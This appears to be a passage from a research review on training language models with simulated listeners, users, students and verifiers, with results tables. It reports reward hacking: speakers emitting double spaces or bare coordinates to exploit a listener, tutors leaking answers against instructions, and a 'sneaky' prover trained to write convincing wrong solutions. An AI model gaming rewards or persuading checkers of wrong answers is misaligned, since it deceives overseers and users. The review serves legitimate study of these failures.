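$$r_t = \frac{d(g_{t-1}) - d(g_t)}{d(g_0)}$$

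where $d(g)$ is the distance from $g$ to the nearest point of the box. It resembles the GuessWhich reward, with words in place of rounds of dialogue.

Take the phrase "man in pink shirt" and suppose the gaze starts 200 pixels from the target. "Man" brings it to 120 pixels, "in" leaves it there, "pink" brings it into the box and "shirt" keeps it there. The shaping rewards are 0.4, 0, 0.6 and 0. They add up to 1, as they do for any phrase that ends on the target, so adding "with short brown hair" earns nothing. Under the any-hit rule all four words earn 1, and so would the four extra ones. (Wright and Suhr rescale the rewards in each batch to run from −1 to 1, which changes the numbers but not their order.)

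The shaping rule can penalise a useful word. In "the cup behind the laptop", for example, the last word may move the gaze to the laptop and further from the cup. The any-hit rule can reward luck. If the target filled a fifth of the picture and the points were random, a path of five points would hit it 67% of the time and a path of fifteen 96%.

For comparison, Wright and Suhr trained other speakers with an ordinary listener, Molmo without the eye-movement training. In one version, the listener pointed once, after the whole description, and the speaker was rewarded only for success. In the others, it pointed after every word so that the same rules could apply.

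### Results with people

The table gives success rates in per cent. The last column is for Qwen2.5-VL, a held-out listener. It had to draw a box that closely matched the target's, which is harder than clicking inside the target's box, so its scores can be compared only with each other.

| Listener and reward rule | People | Words | Seconds to find target | Held-out model |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
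| No training | 75.2 | 15.4 | 8.2 | 46 |
| Gaze, any hit | 80.0 | 9.5 | 7.0 | 52 |
| Gaze, last point | 77.7 | 11.0 | 8.3 | 54 |
| Gaze, before first hit | 73.3 | 4.2 | 4.9 | 54 |
| Gaze, shaping | 75.5 | 4.0 | 5.1 | 51 |
| Ordinary, success alone | 86.0 | 18.1 | 8.8 | 62 |
| Ordinary, any hit | 85.0 | 24.4 | 11.3 | 58 |
| Ordinary, before first hit | 66.8 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 46 |
| Ordinary, shaping | 73.9 | 4.4 | 5.0 | 52 |
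| Descriptions by people | 92.5 | 3.4 | 3.9 | 89 |

Training with the ordinary listener gave the highest accuracy, and training with the gaze listener produced a speaker that used fewer words. The people's column is based on 800 pictures per speaker, so a difference between two speakers has a 95% margin of about four points. The gaze-shaping speaker's accuracy was within that margin of the untrained speaker's, with about a quarter of the words. The any-hit speaker's gain of 4.8 points is just outside the margin, and the further six-point lead of the speaker trained with the ordinary listener is clearly outside it.

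Participants heard the descriptions read aloud, so longer descriptions took longer to hear. They clicked before the audio had finished in 41% of trials with the speaker rewarded only for success, compared with 6% for the gaze-shaping speaker. Much of what the first speaker added seems to have come too late to be useful.

However, the gaze-shaping speaker did not learn when a short description was enough. People used 1.4 words on average when the target was the only prominent object in the picture and 5.0 when there were similar objects around it, while the gaze-shaping speaker used 3.9 and 3.6 respectively. In the pictures with similar objects, its descriptions succeeded 64% of the time, compared with 75% for the speaker rewarded only for success and 85% for people's descriptions.

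### Where the brevity came from

Most of the brevity probably came from rewarding words separately, because the speaker trained with the ordinary listener and the shaping rule produced messages almost as short, at 4.4 words. The two speakers trained with shaping differed in success by 1.6 points, which is within the margin of error.

Predicting the whole gaze path also affected how many words the speaker used. When Wright and Suhr trained another listener on the same eye movements to predict only the final point, its speaker averaged 21.5 words. With the full gaze listener, the speaker trained with the last-point rule averaged 11.9 words in the same test, even though that rule also depends only on where the gaze ends. One plausible reason is that the predicted gaze keeps moving. With the last-point speaker, the gaze stayed on the target after reaching it only 53% of the time, so every further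 word risked losing the reward.

A simple length penalty also worked well. Wright and Suhr took the reward for success alone and subtracted 0.05 for every token. Messages shrank from 19.7 words to 9.5, while success with the held-out model fell only from 61.9% to 61.1%. The gaze listener's any-hit speaker used about as many words but scored 51.8%. Wright and Suhr point out that using gaze avoids tuning a penalty by hand, but on this test the penalty lowered success much less. They did not test the speaker trained with the length penalty on people.

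Imitating human descriptions worked even better. After training on about 88 of them, Molmo scored 60.3% with the held-out model, using 3.3 words on average. Further training on gaze rewards made it worse. Imitation had an advantage, though, because the descriptions came from the same collection as two of the four test sets.

The gaze rewards were also more sensitive to the choice of speaker. Rewarding success alone improved all three vision-language models that Wright and Suhr tried, as measured with the held-out model. Gaze shaping improved only Molmo, whose settings the other two reused, and reduced LLaVA's success from 28% to 21%.

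### Messages that suited the machine

After training, two speakers did better with the held-out model but not with people. The ordinary listener's shaping speaker gained 6 points with the model and lost 1 with people. The gaze listener's before-first-hit speaker gained 9 and lost 2. Both losses are within the margin of error, but gains of 6 and 9 points would have exceeded it. On Wright and Suhr's combined measure of success and brevity, the before-first-hit speaker ranked first among the trained speakers with the model and fifth with people.

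The before-first-hit result shows that a listener trained on human behaviour can still supply a bad reward. The rule gives a reward as soon as the predicted gaze enters the box, even if the gaze is only passing through. With this speaker, the gaze stayed in the box only 37% of the time.

The shaping speaker trained with the ordinary listener began typing double spaces, which appeared in 53% of its messages. Some of the extra spaces fell inside words and garbled the speech that participants heard. Participants asked to see the text in 9% of trials, compared with 5% for the untrained speaker. Wright and Suhr suspect that meaningless tokens gave the listener extra chances to point at the target.

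The ordinary listener's before-first-hit speaker sent nothing but image coordinates in 0.78% of its messages, which the untrained speaker never did. Molmo had learned to understand coordinates, so the listener interpreted these messages correctly, using a skill that a person looking at a photograph doesn't have. The codes in Wang and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, were gibberish that produced arbitrary reactions.

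Training with the gaze listener also produced odd messages. The last-point speaker broke 54% of its messages into fragments, such as "Dark-haired man. Pink shirt. Red-bordered box." The last fragment refers to a box drawn only on the speaker's copy of the picture. Without a KL penalty, the before-first-hit speaker's messages shrank to one or two tokens while its reward kept rising.

### A listener that remembers the conversation

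In Wright and Suhr's game, each description has to be understood on its own. People who keep talking about the same things shorten their descriptions, because they can rely on what they said before. Vaduguru and colleagues trained a speaker to shorten its descriptions in the same way in simulated games, using a listener that receives the earlier turns along with the new message.

At each turn the speaker writes four messages for the target and learns to prefer the shortest that succeeds. Suppose the messages are "a brown dog catching a frisbee on grass", "the dog on the grass", "dog with frisbee" and "brown dog", and only the last one fails. The speaker then learns to prefer "dog with frisbee" to the other three. Length counts only among messages that succeed, so the method doesn't need a weight for trading success against length.

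One of the four messages, picked at random, becomes part of the history, and the game continues. No pair contains messages from different turns, so the speaker is not directly rewarded for shortening a description over time. But once "dog with frisbee" is in the history, "frisbee" alone may be enough for the listener, in which case it becomes the preferred message.

A listener with a memory can guess without using the pictures. If "dog with frisbee" referred to picture B last time, it can answer B again. Vaduguru and colleagues prevented this by showing the listener the pictures a second time, in a new order, before each guess. They trained the listener on ordinary captions, with no data from repeated conversations between people.

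The skill carried over to human listeners. In the 63 games with photographs, messages shrank by up to 41%, and people responded 52% faster by the fourth repetition of a picture. In 60 games with tangrams, abstract shapes that have no standard names, messages became 29% shorter and success rose by 27%.

People also get to know the pictures during a game, which could explain some of the improvement. But by the last repetition they had seen the pictures equally often with every speaker, and they still responded faster to this speaker than to one trained on success alone. In the photograph games, the speaker trained on success alone was more accurate but wordier, and its messages grew 7% longer over a game. Participants showed no clear preference between the speakers in questionnaires after those games.

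Vaduguru and colleagues tested a speaker trained only to be brief, using GPT-5-mini as the listener, and the listener's accuracy on photographs fell almost to chance.

### Paying for length in a text-only game

Stöpler, Asadli and colleagues (2025) asked in *Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards* whether being understood could teach a model grammar, as it may help to teach children. In their text-only game, the speaker, a small language model called T5, reads a passage and writes a summary. A fixed listener, already trained to answer questions, then answers a question about the passage from the summary alone. The reward $A$, from 0 to 1, measures how much the words of the listener's answer overlap with those of the correct answer.

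A speaker could maximise this reward by copying out the whole passage, so Stöpler and colleagues made it pay for length. The score is

$$(1-\lambda)A - \lambda \, \frac{\text{length of summary}}{\text{length of passage}}$$

The weight $\lambda$ is difficult to set. At $\lambda = 0.5$, a summary with an overlap of 0.6 and half the length of the passage scores $0.30 - 0.25 = 0.05$. A fragment with an overlap of 0.2 and a twentieth of the length scores $0.10 - 0.025 = 0.075$, so training favours the fragment. One speaker trained at this weight reduced a paragraph about the Apollo landing sites to "(31 mi) above the Moon."

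Without a length penalty, the summaries grew from about 50% to over 70% of the passage's length and copied more of its wording. With a heavy penalty, they became telegraphic, dropping function words such as "the" and "of". Stöpler and colleagues had found before training that removing such words from a passage hardly affected the listener's answers, so the speaker could shorten its summaries this way without making those answers much worse.

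They also tried penalizing surprisal, the negative log-probability of the summary under the listener. Function words are usually easy to predict, so they add little to the penalty, and leaving them out can make the next word more surprising. A strong surprisal penalty also shortened the summaries, but their grammar stayed close to the original model's.

Neither penalty improved grammar, nor did the reward without a penalty. A speaker that began with random weights and had only brief training on ordinary text learned nothing from the game and soon produced nonsense. These results are limited evidence against learning grammar from communication, because the main experiments lasted only 240 updates and T5 started near chance on the grammar test. *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM* (Padovani, Bunzeck and colleagues, 2025) tried four rewards based on a larger model's replies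 or judgements, and the small model's grammar scores didn't improve much either.

### Which human properties mattered

A reward that closely follows human behaviour can still make an agent's language worse. Liu, Schweitzer and Fourtassi (2026), in *Which Forms of Caregiver Feedback Support Grammar Learning?*, trained reward models to predict how parents would respond to a child's sentence, then used them to train small language models. After initial training on a million words, rewarding sentences whose structure a parent would reuse raised the share of grammatical output by 7.7 percentage points. Rewarding sentences to which a parent would reply with a similar meaning lowered it by 9.2 points. A likely explanation for the drop is that parents often repeat a child's faulty sentence in corrected form, so a reply close in meaning can indicate a mistake.

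The predicted eye movements had a similar problem, since people look at things for reasons other than having understood the message. They were most useful where they showed which words had helped. An ordinary model that responded after every word gave nearly the same result, so the useful property was understanding a message word by word, which doesn't require eye-tracking data. In Vaduguru and colleagues' games, the useful property was memory, because a listener without the earlier turns could not have understood the shortened messages.

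Accuracy depended more on the listener's competence than on its resemblance to a person. Of Wright and Suhr's two listeners, the ordinary one was less human-like but gave the most accurate speaker. However, it lacked human limitations. A person can't find an object from bare coordinates, has trouble with words broken up by spaces, and loses time on a 24-word description, but none of these problems reduced the reward unless the researchers added a penalty for it.

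## What happens when a language model plays the user?

A reference game ends when the listener picks an image, but an assistant's user replies, and the reply determines what the assistant must handle next. Researchers call a language model that plays the user a user simulator. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two roles a simulator can have, producing the user's turns and judging the result.

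Training aims for a high average reward over conversations. In a simplified form of the notation that Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *MIMESIS*, use, the goal is to maximise

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{c \sim (\pi, U)}\,[R(c)]$$

where $\pi$ is the assistant, $U$ is the simulated user, $c$ is a conversation between them and $R(c)$ is its reward.

Unrealistic user turns change which conversations occur, so the assistant trains on the wrong situations. If every simulated traveller gives the dates, the budget and all the passengers' names in the opening message, the assistant never has to ask for them, and it may respond badly when a real traveller writes only "need a flight to Denver". Bad judging changes $R$, so the assistant can get the wrong score even for realistic conversations, for instance because the judge gives long replies higher scores.

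The model that plays the user can also score the conversation. Alternatively, separate judge models can score it, or a program can check whether the assistant completed the task.

### How simulated customers differ from real ones

Zhou and colleagues compared 31 simulators with 451 people on τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks for an airline and a shop. Each of the 165 tasks gives the customer an instruction, such as to book a one-way flight from New York to Seattle. GPT-5.2 played the assistant throughout. Three separate groups of people each did all the tasks, which made it possible to measure how much people differ.

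The resulting User-Sim Index is the average of six scores from 0 to 100. Four of them describe behaviour: communication style, the amount of information in each turn, clarification, and reactions to errors. Each combines several features, such as the share of turns that are polite. If the feature has the value $M$ for the simulator and $H$ for people, its score is

$$\frac{2 \min(M, H)}{M + H} \times 100$$

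GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its turns, compared with 15.3% for people, which gives a score of 48. Only 1.0% of its turns were short, compared with 29.0% for people, which gives a score of 7.

The fifth score depends on how closely the assistant's success rate with simulated customers matches its rate with people on tasks of similar difficulty. The sixth measures how closely the simulator's ratings of the conversations match people's. The table shows the scores for four simulators and, in the first row, the agreement between groups of people.

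| Customer | Style | Information | Clarification | Errors | Success rate | Ratings | Index |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| People | 87 | 98 | 88 | 94 | 92 | 97 | 92.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45 | 87 | 75 | 88 | 88 | 74 | 76.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 47 | 77 | 73 | 88 | 83 | 72 | 73.5 |
| GPT-4o | 32 | 84 | 75 | 72 | 90 | 74 | 71.2 |
| UserLM-8B | 31 | 51 | 57 | 80 | 86 | 67 | 62.0 |

DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest index of all 31. Every simulator in the table fell furthest short on style. Simulators also tended to give a name, an email address and an order number all at once, whereas a real customer would just ask for help with a return. When a conversation went badly, people complained, while simulators often politely tried something else. GPT-4o changed its approach in 19.1% of its turns, compared with 8.4% for people, although these figures cover all turns, not just those after an error.

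Such cooperative customers made the assistant's job easier. It completed 63.6% of the tasks with people and more with most of the general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%. Phan and colleagues report 82.4% to 84.4% with three newer models as customers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5. They also report 63.6% for people, but they name GPT-5.5 as the assistant. If they reused the human result from the earlier study, some of the difference between people and the newer models could come from a better assistant.

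These models are probably cooperative because they learned to be assistants. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) cites several reports of simulators writing long, polite, explanatory turns even when instructed to speak as someone else. Better instructions may not be enough. Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini a persona based on their findings and tested it on 50 tasks. Some features moved closer to people's, but the index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

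### Simulators that object too much

More recent simulators are not always too cooperative. Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, took real conversations in which the assistant had clearly challenged or endorsed one of the user's opinions, and had simulators write the user's next message. A judge model then decided whether each simulated message and each real one pushed back. The table gives the percentage of messages that pushed back.

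| User | After a challenge | After an endorsement |
|---|---:|---:|
| Real users | 20.5 | 8.2 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 27.1 | 27.1 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.8 | 25.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 50.0 | 33.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4 | 23.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.5 | 7.1 |

The Claude models wrote messages for only 200 of the roughly 1,800 conversations, so their figures are less certain. Most of the simulators pushed back more than people did, but every simulator except GPT-6 Luna pushed back more often after a challenge, as people do.

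When GPT-6 Luna played the user, it pushed back much more often if the assistant was wrong. It pushed back against 21% of the assistant's challenges that a judge model considered correct and 49% of those the judge considered incorrect. Real users pushed back against 19% and 24%, respectively. In one conversation, the assistant agreed with the user's claim that nothing ever falls into a black hole. The real user repeated the claim, whereas the simulated user explained why it was wrong.

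An assistant trained with such a user could learn to treat an objection as a sign that it made a mistake. It might then give in to real users, who object almost as often when the assistant is right as when it is wrong. Huang did not train an assistant to test this. The finding also depends on a judge from the same model family as the simulator, though the simulator's pattern was similar when Claude Opus 5.5 judged a sample of the challenges.

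### Changing only the simulator

In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested whether a more realistic simulator produces a better assistant. They trained copies of one small assistant, Qwen2.5-3B, and changed only the simulator. Two other language models scored each conversation from 0 to 10, and the average score was the reward. The judges were given the user's goal, while the assistant had to work it out from the conversation.

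The four simulators all came from the same model with 14 billion parameters:

- The plain role-player followed an instruction to act as a user with a certain goal.
- The role-player with a real opening continued from the first message of a real user.
- The role-player with personas had a random character trait in its instruction, such as impatience.
- The fine-tuned simulator learned to write users' turns from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT.

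In the main test, 283 people wrote a blog post, a personal statement or a piece of creative writing with the help of two assistants. The assistants' replies appeared side by side for at least five turns. The participant chose the better reply each time, and the conversation continued from it.

The assistant trained with the plain role-player won 50.6% of its comparisons with the untrained assistant (95% interval 46.5 to 54.9), so the training had no measurable benefit. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator won 58.1% against the untrained one (54.3 to 61.8) and 57.3% against the one trained with the plain role-player (53.4 to 61.1).

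Using writing tasks may have made the benefit look larger than it would be elsewhere. Suh and colleagues also tested the assistants on WildBench, a set of 1,024 tasks from real conversations, where other judge models check each reply against a list of requirements. The fine-tuned simulator had an advantage of 12.9 percentage points over the plain role-player in creative writing, but the two did not differ significantly in mathematics or coding. The intervals also leave out variation between training runs, because each simulator trained only one assistant.

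### Testing assistants with unfamiliar simulators

Suh and colleagues then paired every assistant with every simulator. They added another fine-tuned simulator that no assistant had trained with. It had learned from WildChat conversations with different assistants in a different period. The table gives the judges' average scores, converted to a scale from 0 to 100. Each column shows one assistant, named after its training partner.

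| Simulator in the test | Untrained | Plain | Real opening | Personas | Fine-tuned |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Plain role-player | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Role-player with real opening | 63.3 | 82.9 | 86.8 | 86.3 | 87.5 |
| Role-player with personas | 63.1 | 79.8 | 82.0 | 83.8 | 84.8 |
| Fine-tuned | 60.9 | 72.9 | 78.2 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| New fine-tuned | 61.1 | 73.0 | 74.7 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

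One assistant was trained with the plain role-player and another with the fine-tuned simulator. The first scored 0.2 points below the second when tested with the plain role-player, but 9.8 points below when tested with the new fine-tuned simulator. A developer who tested the first assistant only with the role-player it was trained with would have missed the larger gap.

When the fine-tuned simulator played the user, the assistant trained with real openings fell further behind the one trained with the fine-tuned simulator as the conversation went on. When the role-player played the user, the difference stayed about the same. The assistant trained with real openings had practiced on the role-player's orderly follow-up messages, which had not prepared it for the simulator's less predictable ones.

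However, when tested with either fine-tuned simulator, the assistant trained with the plain role-player still scored 12 points higher than the untrained assistant, although people did not prefer it. These scores came from the same judge models that had supplied the training reward, and the judges may have rewarded qualities that people care little about. If so, changing the simulator would not have exposed the problem. The fine-tuned simulators may also have been easier to satisfy than people.

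### Does a larger simulator help?

The next table shows the percentage of WildBench requirements that an assistant met after training with simulators of different sizes. The untrained assistant met 51.1%. The 95% margin of error on each figure is about two percentage points.

| Type of simulator | Underlying model | Requirements met |
|---|---|---:|
| Role-player with personas | Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 57.7 |
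| Role-player with personas | Qwen3, 14 billion | 57.5 |
| Role-player with personas | Qwen3, 32 billion | 59.2 |
| Fine-tuned | Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 60.7 |
| Fine-tuned | Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 61.5 |
| Fine-tuned | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 64.8 |

Suh and colleagues conclude that size helps fine-tuned simulators but not role-players. Switching from Qwen2.5 to the more capable Qwen3 at the same size made no difference, which supports the conclusion about role-players. The contrast between the two types is less clear when size increases from 14 to 32 billion parameters. In direct comparisons, the assistant trained with the larger simulator won 56.8% of the time when the simulators were fine-tuned and 53.3% when they were role-players. Each figure has a margin of error of nearly three points, so the two effects may not differ.

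Learning from real users mattered more than size, since even the smallest fine-tuned simulator did at least as well as the largest role-player. This complicates the use of the User-Sim Index, on which UserLM-8B scored 62.0, well below GPT-4o's 71.2, even though it also learned from the users' side of WildChat. Zhou and colleagues think UserLM-8B and similar models had trouble following complicated customer instructions. A simulator could therefore be a good partner for open-ended conversation but a poor one for tasks in which the user has to stick to a detailed goal.

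Phan and colleagues tried to build a simulator, MIMESIS, that is good at both. They trained it on human conversations and on users' reports of what they had been thinking. They also trained it to imitate 13 kinds of difficult behaviour, such as keeping a requirement hidden or changing it halfway through. They then trained one agent with MIMESIS and another with GPT-5.5, using task success as the reward.

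Across eight kinds of task, the agent trained with MIMESIS averaged 29.5 and the other agent averaged 26.1. The MIMESIS agent did better with all nine test simulators, none of which had been used in its training. Another model then turned the simulated user's private thoughts into advice on each reply, and training on this advice raised the average to 31.1. The study did not test the agents with people.

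### Simulators as judges

Zhou and colleagues also used simulators to rate the conversations that people had rated. GPT-5.1 overrated how human the assistant seemed by more than half the scale, and it overestimated how likely the customer was to use the assistant again. Its ratings of whether the assistant had completed the task were slightly lower than people's.

A simulated user that overrates every conversation by the same amount need not harm training, because subtracting a baseline removes the excess. Errors that change which of two conversations scores higher are more serious, and an average rating doesn't show them.

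In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 530 people talked with four language models and ranked them. GPT-4o then repeated the experiment in the role of each participant, based on a profile of that person. Its judgements gave roughly the same overall ranking of the four models as people's did. But they predicted an individual's choices much less well than the person's own repeated judgements did, and they were more sensitive to the position in which a reply appeared. Such a judge can help compare finished assistants, but it is less suitable as a reward, which has to distinguish between individual conversations.

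Fixed rules can also misjudge success. τ-bench counts a task as successful if the company's database ends up in the expected state. Of the conversations that failed this check, human customers rated 70.6% as successful, and of those that passed, they rated 33% as unsuccessful or only partly successful. The customers may have been wrong in some of these cases, since they could not inspect the database.

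A single simulator can also fill both roles. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026) trained simulators to write a private assessment before each user turn, including a 1-to-5 rating of the assistant's last reply. Real users had not left such ratings, so Gemini 3.1 Pro inferred them from the conversations.

The researchers compared the simulators' ratings with those of people in 909 conversations about mathematics and document writing. The rank correlation was 0.38 for the smallest simulator, compared with 0.24 for a model of the same size that was only given instructions. The largest simulator's correlation was no higher than 0.38, so the simulators' ratings matched people's only roughly.

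Naous and colleagues then used the smallest simulator to train an assistant. The assistant met 41.4% of WildBench's requirements when the simulator's own ratings were the reward, 41.1% when a separate judge supplied the reward, and 28.8% before training. The first two figures are too close to show that either reward is better, but using the simulator's ratings took less than half the computation. However, the same flaw in the simulator can then affect both the user's turns and the score. The study did not test the trained assistants with people.

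### Simulated students

A third way to obtain a reward is to measure what the simulated person can do after the conversation. Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, trained a mathematics tutor with a language model as the student. They used problems that the student model solved no more than 60% of the time on its own. After each conversation, the student model attempted the problem several times, and the reward was the share of correct answers.

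Tutoring is close to a reference game, but a tutor can succeed most quickly by stating the answer. A tutor rewarded only for the student's success raised the student's success rate by 36 points and gave away the solution in 89.5% of conversations, despite instructions not to.

Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues therefore added a judge model. It checked each conversation for leaked answers and for helpfulness, twice each, and every check had to be positive for the conversation to pass. The reward became

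$$r = r_{\text{solve}} - \lambda \, (1 - r_{\text{judge}})$$

where $r_{\text{solve}}$ is the share of correct answers and $r_{\text{judge}}$ is 1 if the conversation passes and 0 otherwise. Suppose the student solves a problem 90% of the time after hearing the answer and 40% of the time after a good hint. Stating the answer then earns $0.9 - \lambda$ and the hint earns 0.4, so hints are the better choice once $\lambda$ is above 0.5.

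The table gives the improvement in the student's success rate in percentage points and the percentage of conversations in which the tutor gave away the solution, according to a different judge model.

| Tutor | Student's improvement | Solutions given away |
|---|---:|---:|
| Untrained | 11.3 | 29.3 |
| λ = 0 | 36.2 | 89.5 |
| λ = 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1 |
| λ = 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6 |
| λ = 1 | 24.7 | 18.4 |
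| λ = 1.25 | 29.1 | 15.1 |
| λ = 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4 |

With the penalty at $\lambda = 0.75$, the student improved more than twice as much as with the untrained tutor, and the tutor gave away far fewer solutions. The figures do not change steadily with $\lambda$, probably because training runs vary.

When $\lambda$ is greater than 1, any conversation that passes earns more than any that fails. The tutor trained with $\lambda = 1.25$ still gave away 15.1% of the solutions. The training judge may have missed some of these leaks. Tutors with a low penalty also found ways to give away part of an answer, such as asking the student "2+3=?" as the last step.

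Even with the penalty, the reward can count copying as understanding, because the student model retries the same problem with the conversation still in its context. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues acknowledge that a real test of learning would come later and use new problems, and that they did not test the tutor on real students. Real students may also push harder for the answer than the student model does. *Evaluating Answer Leakage Robustness of LLM Tutors against Adversarial Student Attacks* (2026) found that specialised tutors gave away the answer in roughly half of conversations with simulated students who pressed for it.

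### An assistant that learned to ask people better questions

Training with a role-playing model can produce an assistant that works better with people. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) trained an assistant to ask questions before writing a description for an image generator. They started with detailed descriptions of photographs, removed up to 15 details from each and turned the rest into a short request. They gave the simulated user the full description and told it to answer only what the assistant asked. The reward was the share of the missing details that appeared in the assistant's final description.

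With simulated users, training raised this share from 28% to 78%. When neither assistant could ask questions, the trained one did no better than the untrained one, so the improvement came from its questions and not from better guesses.

The researchers then ran a study with 76 people, having published their plan in advance. In each of 456 rounds, a participant looked at a photograph, wrote a request for a similar image and answered as many questions as they liked. Both assistants' questions brought the final image closer to the photograph than an image made from the request alone. The improvement was about twice as large with the trained assistant, by a model's measure of similarity. Participants also answered fewer questions with it, 2.8 per round instead of 4.9, and finished about a minute and a half sooner. But the trained assistant's questions were longer, and participants read and wrote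 more words in total.

This simulator had an easier task than the role-players in Suh and colleagues' experiment. It only had to answer questions about a description, and a real person looking at the photograph would give similar answers. The reward depended on details that the researchers had removed, so a judge's taste mattered less. The study compared the trained assistant only with its untrained version, so it doesn't show whether a more realistic simulator would have produced a better assistant.

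Simulated users can also prepare an agent for people who leave out necessary information. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) trained small tool-using agents with users who withheld some of it. With the smaller of two models, the agent trained this way did about as well with fully informative users as an agent trained with such users. All of the users were simulated, so the study did not test people who naturally give incomplete requests.

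Pranav M R and colleagues had expected impatience to matter in the same way. They trained a second assistant with simulated users who could stop answering after a random number of questions, but it did no better than the first assistant with impatient simulated users. Instead of stopping at random, real participants answered fewer questions when the questions were better, perhaps because they felt they had already said enough.

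## What if the speaker is rewarded for being believed?

Understanding a message is different from accepting it. In a reference game, the researchers know the target, so the reward depends on what the listener picks, not on whether it finds the speaker convincing. Many assistants instead learn from a listener that judges their answers, so they can earn reward by persuading it that a wrong answer is right.

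Suppose a speaker answers 60% of questions correctly, and its listener accepts 90% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones, which is 70% of all answers. Raising the speaker's accuracy to 80% would raise acceptance to 80%. Acceptance would also reach 80% if accuracy stayed the same but the wrong answers became persuasive enough for the listener to accept 65% of them. A speaker rewarded for acceptance would receive the same reward in both cases.

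### A small verifier in place of a person

In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues trained a language model to solve school mathematics problems in a way that people can check. They call the speaker a prover and the listener a verifier. The terms come from a branch of computer science in which a powerful prover makes a claim and a weaker verifier questions it before deciding whether to accept it.

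The researchers first rewarded the prover only for correct final answers. Its accuracy rose, but it started to solve each problem in several ways, and its solutions eventually became largely unintelligible. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), a summary of the same research, reports that people who had 45 seconds to check a solution made nearly twice as many errors with these solutions as with less optimised ones.

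Kirchner and colleagues therefore looked for a prover and a verifier that together have two properties:

- Completeness: the prover's solutions are correct, and the verifier accepts them.
- Soundness: the verifier rejects every wrong solution that any prover of the same kind could write.

Rewarding acceptance alone favours a verifier that accepts everything, which soundness rules out. Neural networks can't meet either condition perfectly, so the goal in the experiment was a verifier that would accept correct solutions at a high rate and wrong solutions written to mislead at a low rate.

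Both models came from the GPT-4 family. In the main experiment, the verifier was pretrained with about a thousandth of the prover's compute, so it could not solve the problems as well as the prover. Training alternated between the two models for several rounds.

In the verifier's phase, the verifier gives each solution $z$ a score $V(z)$ and learns from pairs of solutions to the same problem. Apart from a small term that keeps the scores near zero, its loss is

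$$-\log \sigma\big(V(z_{\text{right}}) - V(z_{\text{wrong}})\big)$$

which is the formula for training a preference reward model, with an answer key in place of the raters. If the right solution scores 1 and the wrong one 0, the loss is 0.31. If the scores are the other way round, it is 1.31.

In the prover's phase, an instruction assigns the prover one of two roles at random. The helpful prover should write correct solutions that convince the verifier, and the sneaky prover should write wrong solutions that convince it. The prover writes a batch of solutions for a problem, and $V'$ is a solution's score minus the batch average. The reward is

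$$R = \begin{cases} V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and the solution suits the role} \\ -V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and it does not} \\ -1 & \text{if } V' \le 0 \end{cases}$$

Suppose four solutions score 4, 2, 0 and −2, so that $V'$ is 3, 1, −1 and −3, and that the first is wrong and the second is right. The helpful prover's rewards are −3, 1, −1 and −1, so it is penalized more for a convincing mistake than for an unconvincing one. The sneaky prover's rewards are 3, −1, −1 and −1.

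### Retraining the verifier on its own failures

The next verifier trains on the sneaky prover's successes, labelled as wrong, whereas a fixed listener would keep making the same mistakes. OpenAI explains that the same trick then stops working, so the prover has to find another. Each new verifier starts from the original weights and trains on a mixture of solutions from all the earlier rounds, so its training data still includes the old tricks.

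The verifier is trained to predict whether the answer was correct, which the prover cannot change, whereas a joint listener is trained to predict whatever the speaker intended. The sneaky prover also makes a private code harder to sustain. If the helpful prover marked its correct solutions with an odd phrase, the sneaky prover could earn reward by adding the phrase to wrong ones, and the next verifier would learn to ignore it.

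That protection depends on the details of the reward. Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that gave a solution its full score if it suited the role and a fixed penalty otherwise. The two roles then developed different styles, and a very small model could tell them apart throughout training. A verifier can then do well by recognising the style instead of checking the mathematics. With the main reward, the roles were easy to tell apart in the first round but almost indistinguishable by the last.

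To test the verifiers, Kirchner and colleagues trained separate provers only to mislead them, using three rewards. Verifiers from later rounds generally took longer to exploit. After the initial round, none of the three attacks succeeded within 8,000 training steps against verifiers with a hundredth of the prover's compute. Verifiers with a thousandth were still vulnerable to two of the attacks until round 4.

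Training also depended on the verifier's size relative to the prover. It went well when the verifier had between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the prover's compute. When the verifier had only a ten-thousandth, training was unstable and the prover's solutions were poor. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the solutions were often correct but hard to read, and later verifiers were no more robust than earlier ones. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier similar to itself, although they could not rule out badly chosen training settings as the cause.

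### Whether people could check the solutions

The main test collected 15,983 judgements from 75 people, with 45 seconds per solution. Each person received equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, so they could not do well by accepting everything. Pay did not depend on accuracy, and nobody worked for more than four hours.

People judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and more quickly as the rounds went on. By the end, its solutions were as easy to check as those of the starting model, which had learned from human-written mathematics, and many more were correct. According to OpenAI, the prover kept half the accuracy gain from training for correctness alone.

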